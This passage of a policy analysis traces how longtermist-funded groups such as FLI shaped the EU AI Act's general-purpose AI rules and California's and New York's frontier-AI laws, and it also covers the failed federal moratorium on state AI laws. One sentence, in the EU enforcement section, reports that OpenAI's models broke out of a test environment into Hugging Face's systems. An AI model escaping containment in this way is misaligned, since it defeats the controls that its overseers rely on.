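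Smaller European companies had a financial reason to want the rules to cover model developers. If Google built a model and a small firm in Lyon turned it into a hiring tool, the firm would have to prove that the tool complied with the law, perhaps without access to the information it needed. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who runs the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign a letter against the rules, and that the alliance had advised them to refuse. FLI relied heavily on the small-business argument, so its case appealed to governments with no interest in existential risk.

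FLI's 2022 papers barely hint at extinction. They describe GPT-3's bias against Muslims, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. This emphasis may have been tactical, since FLI's priorities were well known, but it made an alliance with digital-rights groups possible. In June 2022, an FLI researcher and a fellow of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wrote *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), which objected that the first official drafts did not address these harms. That October, European Digital Rights, Access Now and Bits of Freedom were among ten groups behind a joint letter, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

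Mozilla (2022), which makes the Firefox browser and is outside the longtermist network, made a similar case in a brief dated six days before ChatGPT's release. It warned that the drafts might relieve some of the world's largest companies of responsibility for harms their technology caused. It also noted that the proposed definitions would cover ordinary cloud services that recognize objects in pictures, a flaw that FLI's definition shared.

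### The lobbying against it

Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the requirements would be difficult or impossible for their developers to meet. Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency, which had taken over from France, arguing that the law needed no section on general-purpose systems. That September, OpenAI sent officials a paper, which TIME obtained the following year, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The US government sent the Czech presidency an unofficial paper the same month, raising much the same objections.

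These companies had far more resources than FLI. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl add up the lobbying spending that the digital industry declares in the EU's Transparency Register. Their totals were €97 million a year in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023) cites the 16 percent rise from 2021 to 2023. In the 2021 count, Google declared €5.75 million, Facebook €5.5 million and Microsoft €5.25 million. FLI's three-person office presumably cost a small fraction of what Google declared. It is unclear how much of the industry's spending went on the AI Act, because the register doesn't separate AI from other subjects and two other major laws on technology companies were under negotiation at the start of the period.

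Meeting records show a similar pattern. By January 2023 members of Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with lobbyists, and companies and trade associations accounted for 56 percent of them. Google had 28, the European consumer organization 18 and Microsoft 14. FLI is not in the top ten, so it had nine or fewer recorded meetings. But most members did not have to report meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, never had to. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, is one of the few people to have described FLI's work on the record, and his contacts with it might not appear in the count.

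The lobbying may have had some effect on the Council, which ended up closer to the companies' position. On December 6, 2022, governments adopted a common position that kept general-purpose systems in the law but left the Commission to decide later which requirements would apply and how. Schyns calculated that this postponed the question by at least a year and a half. The Council adopted its position less than a week after ChatGPT appeared, too soon for the chatbot to have changed it.

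### After ChatGPT

Parliament's position changed the most after ChatGPT's release. Early in 2023, its working text still left general-purpose AI aside, with a margin note that negotiators would treat it separately. On June 14, 2023, Parliament voted to make developers of every foundation model, large or small, reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data, test their models and register them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) says that the furor over ChatGPT "kicked that debate into higher gear", and probably nothing else could have moved Parliament so far in a few months.

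FLI contributed to the furor with its March 2023 letter calling for a pause. In April, 12 members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who led the work on the AI Act, published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed attention, and they promised rules designed for foundation models. This is better evidence of influence than the article numbers, because the members named FLI's letter. However, they had already been working on the subject, and the letter got its huge audience mostly because people had just spent four months using ChatGPT.

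Some fierce critics of longtermism wanted the same result. That spring, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute joined researchers from the AI Now Institute and Mozilla in a brief arguing that Europe should regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not exempt the original developers. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 signatories. Gebru's concern about these models did not depend on FLI. Google had fired her after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, and she has since criticized the longtermist movement at length.

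The biggest threat to the rules came in the autumn of 2023, when negotiators were discussing heavier duties for the most capable models, and France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) attributes their opposition mainly to a wish to protect two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister then advising Mistral, played a key role in the French position, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. He had also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the law would harm Europe's competitiveness.

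France was now opposing the kind of duties its own Council presidency had introduced 18 months earlier, in May 2022. Hardly any French company would have had to pay for them then, because Mistral was not founded until April 2023. This suggests that France's earlier support depended less on arguments about risk than on the belief that American companies would bear the cost.

The Future of Life Institute campaigned against the change, calling voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation" in *Protect the EU AI Act*. On November 19, the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers and added codes of practice for the top tier. A draft of December 6, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted open-source models from most of the duties. Negotiators reached a deal two days later.

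### The 10^25 threshold

Under the final law, every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can skip the first two. Developers of models with "systemic risk", open or not, must also evaluate the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Some summaries, such as *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), wrongly attach this threshold to the documentation duties, which also apply to much smaller models.

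The European threshold, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of the American one. A training run of that size cost about $14 million on the assumptions used earlier for Biden's order. The difference had an immediate effect, because GPT-4 was above the European threshold but below the American one.

No document shows who chose 10^25 as the threshold. FLI's 2022 papers defined general-purpose systems by their capabilities and proposed no compute threshold. Other longtermist-funded groups have a better claim to have influenced the method. The Centre for the Governance of AI's paper suggested a compute threshold in July 2023, and The Future Society, a think tank that has received money from Tallinn's fund, published a plan for tiered duties that September, a month before the negotiators took up tiers. But the politics of that December are enough to explain the number without any lobbying. Parliament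 would hardly have accepted a limit of 10^26, which would have excluded GPT-4. A limit of 10^24 would soon have covered Mistral's models, one of which, released that month, outperformed the original ChatGPT and was still well below 10^25.

### How much was FLI's doing

The table sets each official text beside the requests that preceded it.

| Date | Official text | Requests and objections shortly before |
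|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission: no rules aimed at general-purpose models | FLI comments on an earlier policy paper |
| November 2021 | Slovenia: general-purpose systems exempt | August: FLI asks developers to assess all uses; DIGITALEUROPE wants duties moved to users |
| May 2022 | France: covered if they might be used for high-risk purposes | March: FLI proposes articles with outside checks |
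| *November 30, 2022* | *ChatGPT released* | *October and November: joint letter from ten groups; Mozilla brief* |
| December 2022 | Council: covered, details postponed | July to September: Google, OpenAI and the US government object |
| June 2023 | Parliament: duties for all foundation models | March and April: FLI pause letter; brief from Gebru and others |
| December 2023 | Deal: light duties for all, heavier ones above 10^25 | July: FLI asks again for outside checks; autumn: France, Germany and Italy object |

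FLI did moderately well in getting what it asked for. As FLI mainly wanted, the law covers general-purpose models and puts duties on the companies that build them. It requires companies to assess misuse and new risks only for the largest models. The public register FLI requested became a list of systemic-risk models that the Commission keeps. The law does not include the outside check before release that FLI requested in March 2022 and again in its recommendations to the trilogue negotiators (Future of Life Institute (2023)).

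FLI also campaigned on the ban on manipulative AI. The Commission's proposal banned only "subliminal" techniques. FLI wanted a wider ban that did not require proof of intent, and Tudorache took up the wider ban. The final law also covers deceptive techniques, and it applies when a system has either the aim or the effect of distorting behavior. It does not include FLI's phrase about harm to "society at large". Few other groups pressed as specifically on intent, so this may be a better example of FLI's influence than the more famous one.

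In *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists its papers and dates but doesn't claim credit for any provision of the law. According to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico profile, however, FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the law, and Google and Microsoft often lost arguments with it. Zenner called its staff pragmatic and legally competent, if "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". These accounts are evidence only of FLI's reputation, but Zenner had no obvious reason to flatter it, and the profile appeared before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable.

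*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), a Peking University undergraduate thesis, reconstructed the decision from public documents and reached a different conclusion. It found that small European firms influenced the outcome more than the multinationals did, because they shared the EU's wish for technological independence. That fits both the French draft of 2022 and the French opposition of 2023, though small firms were on both sides.

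Without FLI, the AI Act would very probably still regulate general-purpose models. Once ChatGPT had 100 million users, a Parliament with many Green and Social Democratic members wasn't going to pass an AI law that ignored it. FLI's influence was probably greatest in the six or seven months before the French draft, when the question was obscure, the official text exempted the models, and most digital-rights groups were busy with facial recognition and policing. If the Slovenian exemption had survived until December 2022, Parliament would have faced a Council formally opposed to any rules for these models, and the final duties might have been weaker or come in a later law. We can only guess how likely France was to keep the exemption without FLI. Voss, ALLAI and several governments were already pushing against it.

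This case fits poorly with the capture narrative's claim that longtermists serve AI companies. The best-known longtermist-funded group in Brussels spent two years arguing for duties that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were trying to avoid. It was allied with digital-rights organizations of the kind that distrust its counterparts in Washington.

### The code of practice

The law does not specify how a developer should evaluate a model or decide that a risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice provides that detail, and companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the law. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, and more than 1,000 people and organizations took part, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

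Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2023 paper, was a vice-chair of the group on how companies govern risk internally. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of Parliament known for criticizing the power of technology companies, chaired that group. If the network includes anyone whose research center has taken Open Philanthropy's money, at least two of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs belonged to it, and both worked on the chapter for systemic-risk models. The network therefore had more direct access to a binding regime than in most of the American cases, although almost anyone would have considered Bengio an obvious choice.

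Companies had access too. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the text, and that the US government's mission to the EU had sent a letter opposing it. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

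One change to the code bears directly on the fear that existential risk draws attention away from nearer harms. Early drafts required every developer of a systemic-risk model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this optional. The final code, published that July, requires developers to assess four risks. Longtermists have worked for years on three of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; and cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation.

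Deborah Raji could fairly say she had warned about a list like this, but it is less clear that longtermists caused it. The companies wanted a shorter list, and discrimination was costly for them to assess. The law also ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. That fits weapons better than bias, since a small model can discriminate as well as a large one. The final code calls for outside evaluators in many cases, so FLI's oldest request was partly met, though the code is voluntary and allows exceptions. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

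### Delay and enforcement

In mid-2025 European companies asked the EU to postpone the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, Pinsent Masons reported. The duties for general-purpose models still took effect on schedule on August 2, 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them for another year. An amending law has since delayed the rules for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that an early round of talks on the delay collapsed over machinery and medical devices.

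The part of the law that FLI worked on hardest is in force, while the part that protects job applicants from biased software is not. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame the technology industry for this. In an analysis published in January in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026), they trace the proposals for the amending law to requests from large technology companies and do not point to any safety group.

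Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to fix or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It has few people for this work, with 36 in the unit that evaluates models (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

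Days before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had found out from "a corporate blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

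## State laws on frontier AI in California and New York

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organizations that propose it or help to write and promote it, and legislative staff name them in public analyses. Nobody therefore disputes that longtermist-funded groups worked on the state's bills about frontier models. How much of what they wanted became law is less clear, because the governor vetoed their first bill and signed a much milder one a year later.

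Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action.

Of the bill's three sponsors, one was clearly longtermist-funded, one was partly so, and one had little connection with the movement. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received $11.1 million from Open Philanthropy. The last of those grants was an exit grant, made four months before Wiener introduced the bill, and all of them went to the charity, not to its lobbying arm. The grants helped build the organization, but they do not show that Open Philanthropy paid for this campaign. Encode Justice began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California ballot measure that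 would have used algorithms to help decide who stayed in jail before trial. It has taken money from the Future of Life Institute and from the Omidyar Network, which is not a longtermist funder. Economic Security California Action is best known for promoting guaranteed incomes.

### What SB 1047 would have done

The first version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's order, and any model likely to perform as well as one that large. Before training a covered model, a developer would have to decide whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates and write safety guidance.

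The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was narrower. It applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, the bill required the developer to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required an outside auditor to check compliance every year from 2026, and operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

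This went well beyond Biden's order, which required developers only to submit reports, but developers still did not need a license from the state to train or release anything.

SB 1047's $100 million test would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for Biden's order, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million, so the bill would have applied. At $1 an hour, the same run costs $70 million and would have been exempt. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but the dollar threshold would only have risen with inflation.

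### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener made his largest concessions on August 15. Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) somebody else's model would have no duties under the bill, which addressed a complaint from open-source developers. The attorney general would enforce the law, and an existing agency would take over some of the division's work, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

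Developers would also have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says this change was probably less rigorous but offered more legal certainty, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years.

Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to a TechCrunch report cited in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Anthropic had objected most to rules that the state could enforce before any harm occurred. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic still had complaints, including about the existing agency's power to set binding requirements for auditors. The bill had become stricter on that point,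 because the division proposed in the earlier version could only have issued optional guidance. The amendments also required companies to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the state.

Calvin credited the changes to academics, start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies, so it is hard to say which ones Anthropic won alone. But the order of events is clearer than in most of the federal cases. Anthropic asked for changes in July, Wiener made many of them in August, and Anthropic gave the bill cautious support within about a week. The AI company closest to the longtermist network was weakening a bill that a longtermist-funded group had sponsored. This counts against the view that such groups write whatever rules Anthropic wants, though Anthropic did get much of what it asked for.

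### Newsom's veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta and former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the amended bill. The Legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He did not reject the bill's purpose, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that "safety protocols must be adopted".

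Newsom's objection to regulating models by size cannot have been decisive, because he signed SB 53 a year later. That law applies its main duties only to the largest models from companies with large revenues, and it also ignores the setting in which people use them. The two bills differed in how much they required of companies. His demand for better evidence seems more sincere, since he asked a group of experts to supply it. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he announced their recruitment on the day of the veto.

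The veto message is also evidence on whether talk of catastrophe pushes nearer problems off the agenda. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks posed by AI" in the previous 30 days, and that the Legislature had sent him proposals on deepfakes, privacy and jobs. SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill he vetoed, got most of the press coverage of AI in Sacramento that summer, but legislators still passed the other bills.

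### The governor's experts

It would be hard to argue that longtermist-funded organizations controlled the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Three academics led the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had criticized SB 1047 in Fortune while the Legislature was considering it. Deborah Raji, one of the longtermist network's best-known critics, helped write the group's report. At least three of the 24 people who reviewed the draft worked at centers that Open Philanthropy had funded: Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Helen Toner of CSET.

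Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, endorsed many of the less coercive measures in SB 1047. They wanted companies to disclose how they test for risks and secure their models, report dangerous incidents and accept independent assessment. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who probe models for flaws. They took no position on any bill and did not recommend letting the state block a release.

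Bommasani and colleagues also reported that the evidence Newsom had asked for was arriving. Signs that AI could help novices make weapons had grown stronger even between their draft in March 2025 and their final report in June. They cited the companies' own disclosures, including OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. Another possible explanation for why Newsom accepted a law in 2025 is therefore that the models had improved and the companies were acknowledging it.

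The working group is good evidence that support for disclosure also developed independently. It is weaker evidence that California would have taken up the subject anyway, because Newsom recruited the group in response to SB 1047.

### From SB 53's first draft to the final law

Wiener's second bill at first contained only whistleblower protections and a proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that had also been part of SB 1047. The state senate approved that version 37–0 in May 2025. Wiener added the safety rules later, after the working group reported, so the vote is weak evidence of support for them.

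The network was nearly as involved in the new bill as in the earlier one. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a co-sponsor. The Secure AI Project's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had previously chosen grants at Open Philanthropy and run the Future Fund, FTX's longtermist grant program.

In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened the bill by adding yearly outside audits from 2030 and a requirement that companies disclose whether they could shut down their models. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to have that ability. The committee also exempted developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

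Amendments on September 5 reversed most of this. They removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also let companies keep confidential their assessments of models used internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the purpose was "to address opposition concerns". One change made the law stricter by counting a risk as catastrophic if it threatened more than 50 people instead of more than 100.

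The Assembly approved the bill 45–7, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The Office of the Governor of California described the bill's contents as "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law does not set a standard that the framework must meet. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

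The bill only partly implemented the experts' recommendations, although Wiener's office called it an implementation of them. The law omits protection for outside researchers and the independent audits that earlier drafts had included. It also exempts companies with lower revenue from its main duties. Under the final text, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would be exempt. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that small companies can build risky models, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning in opposing the bill, with the Chinese developer DeepSeek as their example.

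### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores wrote the bill. The industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future later opposed Bores when he ran for Congress. New York does not list outside groups as official sponsors of bills, so their role in the drafting is harder to establish than in California.

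The RAISE Act, as passed by the New York legislature, was closer to California's SB 1047 than to its SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

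Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her. City & State New York (2025) called her proposed changes a complete rewrite. Legislators could not accept so much weakening, and for a time neither side compromised. Legislators eventually got some provisions restored, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19 on condition that the Legislature amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

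According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law "closely tracks" California's in many respects. It keeps the 72-hour deadline. Unlike SB 53, it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad, so the department could eventually require more than California does.

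| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety testing | Required before release; yearly outside audits | Developer sets and publishes its own approach | Required under a written protocol | Developer sets and publishes its own approach |
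| Liability | For failing to take reasonable care against critical harm; no release if risk is unreasonable | For breaking disclosure rules or its own framework | For breaking the protocol rules; no release if risk is unreasonable | For breaking disclosure rules or its own framework |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
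| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Employees and contractors, in the version California's committee compared | No separate protection |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What the sponsors kept

SB 1047's sponsors are known, so its provisions can serve as a list of what they were willing to ask for. The next table compares ten of those provisions with SB 53.

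| Provision the sponsors backed in SB 1047 | In SB 53? | Who removed or weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| New state regulator | No | Wiener cut the division in August 2024; Newsom's veto ended the supervisory board that remained |
| Safety certificates under penalty of perjury | No | Wiener, August 2024 |
| No release of unreasonably risky models | No | Newsom |
| Ability to shut a model down | No | Newsom; a disclosure rule came back in July 2025 and went in September |
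| Yearly outside audits | No | Newsom; the Assembly committee restored them for 2030, and the September amendments cut them |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | No | Newsom |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Weakened to 15 days in most cases | Wiener's new bill |
| Whistleblower protection | Weakened | September amendments removed contractors |
| Written safety protocol | Yes, but the developer decides what it contains | Wiener's new bill |
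| CalCompute | A plan, with construction dependent on later funding | Already conditional on funding in SB 1047 |

SB 53 dropped six of the ten, including everything that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Its fines are also smaller. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 allowed a first fine of up to $100 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million. SB 53 is stricter in one respect. It allows a fine when a company merely fails to publish its framework, whereas SB 1047, after the August amendments, allowed none unless the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

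### How far the law exceeds existing practice

SB 53's supporters said it would require little beyond what AI companies were already doing. The Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Both wanted the signature of a governor who had vetoed a stricter bill, so they had reason to make this one sound modest. Opponents had the opposite incentive, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill required "an impractical level of detailed planning".

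The law's text mostly supports the sponsors' description. Large developers were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models. The law added the summaries on internal use, the incident reports, the protection for employees and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also made the frameworks enforceable, though a company can revise its framework at any time, even to weaken it, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

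Anthropic wrote that without the law, laboratories under competitive pressure could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs. This is a better argument for the law than its resemblance to existing practice. If Anthropic is right, the law's benefit is that companies keep doing safety work they would otherwise have stopped, and a comparison with their 2025 practices will underestimate that benefit. Nobody can directly observe what companies would have stopped doing, and the state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

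The sponsors did not regard SB 53 as enough. When the Secure AI Project endorsed Tom Steyer in the 2026 race for governor, Beckstead praised his commitment to mandatory safety testing before a product goes to market and mandatory minimum safety standards, according to Steyer's campaign. Those measures resemble what Newsom had vetoed.

SB 1047 still appears to have influenced later law. After the veto, Calvin said in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office that the bill had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety". Advocates often make such claims after a defeat, but the dated documents support a narrower one, that SB 1047 led to the veto, which led to the working group, whose report led to the safety rules in SB 53. The documents for each step refer to the previous one. Without SB 1047, California would probably still have passed laws on deepfakes and chatbots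 in 2025, but it is hard to see why it would have passed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

How much of this the sponsors caused depends on whether Wiener would have acted without them. He had published an outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023, before Biden's order, and he represents the city where many people who worry about AI live and work. He might well have found other help. Support for SB 53 also extended well beyond the longtermist network. The supporters listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included the state labor federation, Common Sense Media, the University of California and Mothers Against Media Addiction, as well as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research. The sponsors probably had a large effect on whether California regulated catastrophic risk by 2025, and a small effect on how strictly it did so.

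### What copied wording shows

The bills share a good deal of language, so their sources are easy to trace. SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second" with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Biden's order used almost the same words and the same numbers. Two drafters are unlikely to have chosen "transitively connected" independently, so whoever wrote the California definition almost certainly worked from the order. The phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which follows 10^26 in the order, also appears in SB 1047 and SB 53.

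New York's original fines also support the view that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, influenced later bills. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million, and it set fines at 10 percent of a model's computing costs, rising to 30 percent for later violations. The RAISE Act that the Legislature passed had maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, exactly 10 and 30 percent of $100 million. Its drafters had evidently read SB 1047. The fines are better evidence of influence than the shared threshold because the figures are less obvious.

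Copied language shows where a bill's wording came from, but not why legislators wanted a law. Lawyers reuse definitions because it saves work and because courts and companies already know them. Companies ask states to use the same terms so that they can comply with several laws at once. By 2025 almost any state bill on frontier models would have used the threshold of 10^26 operations, whoever promoted it, so the threshold is very weak evidence that longtermist-funded groups shaped a bill.

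Some people repeated the compute threshold without understanding it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrongly described SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", the same mistake that journalists had made about Biden's order.

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and in 2025 Illinois was considering a bill with similar aims. If more states copy California, more laws will contain the 10^26 compute threshold, and advocates may report each one as a victory. Counting these laws would be misleading, because copying California can weaken a bill. Hochul's amendments made New York's RAISE Act more like California's law, and in doing so removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut its largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

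## US federal AI policy since January 2025

When President Trump took office in January 2025, most of the officials who had worked with longtermist-funded researchers left the White House, and their replacements disliked longtermism. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, the venture capitalist Trump chose as his AI adviser, has repeatedly attacked "doomers" and the effective altruists who fund them.

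The change of government is a rough natural experiment. If Biden's AI policies depended on the network's access to officials, they should have faded when that access ended, but they should have survived or come back if officials had their own reasons for adopting them.

The results from 2025 were mixed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and nothing replaced its reporting requirement for more than a year. But he kept most of the chip controls on China, and the AI Safety Institute continued testing models after the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026, the administration began stopping companies from releasing models, which Biden's order had not authorized the government to do.

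### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Markup (2025) reported that Stanford researchers had counted 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016, and that the ban threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals in California. The ban would probably also have blocked the laws on frontier models that California and New York adopted later that year, so the groups behind those laws had a lot to lose.

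Ted Cruz, who had attacked RAND over Biden's order the previous September, led the effort in the Senate and tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the ban would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety online. According to Inside Privacy, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker, five-year version that exempted some kinds of law. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 on July 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

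By then Congress had heard from an unusually wide range of opponents. State legislators and attorneys general had sent letters, according to StateScoop, and Republican governors had sent one to the leaders of both chambers, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

| Opponents | What they did |
|---|---|
| State legislators | More than 260, from all 50 states, warned that the ban would remove protections against deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination |
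| Attorneys general | 40 signed a letter calling it "irresponsible" |
| Republican governors | 17 opposed it, and a group of them asked congressional leaders to remove it |
| Democrats in Congress | Opposed it as a bloc; Cantwell co-sponsored the amendment |
| Conservatives in Congress | Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz; Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the whole budget bill |
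| Child-safety and consumer groups | Common Sense Media and Public Citizen campaigned to protect state laws |
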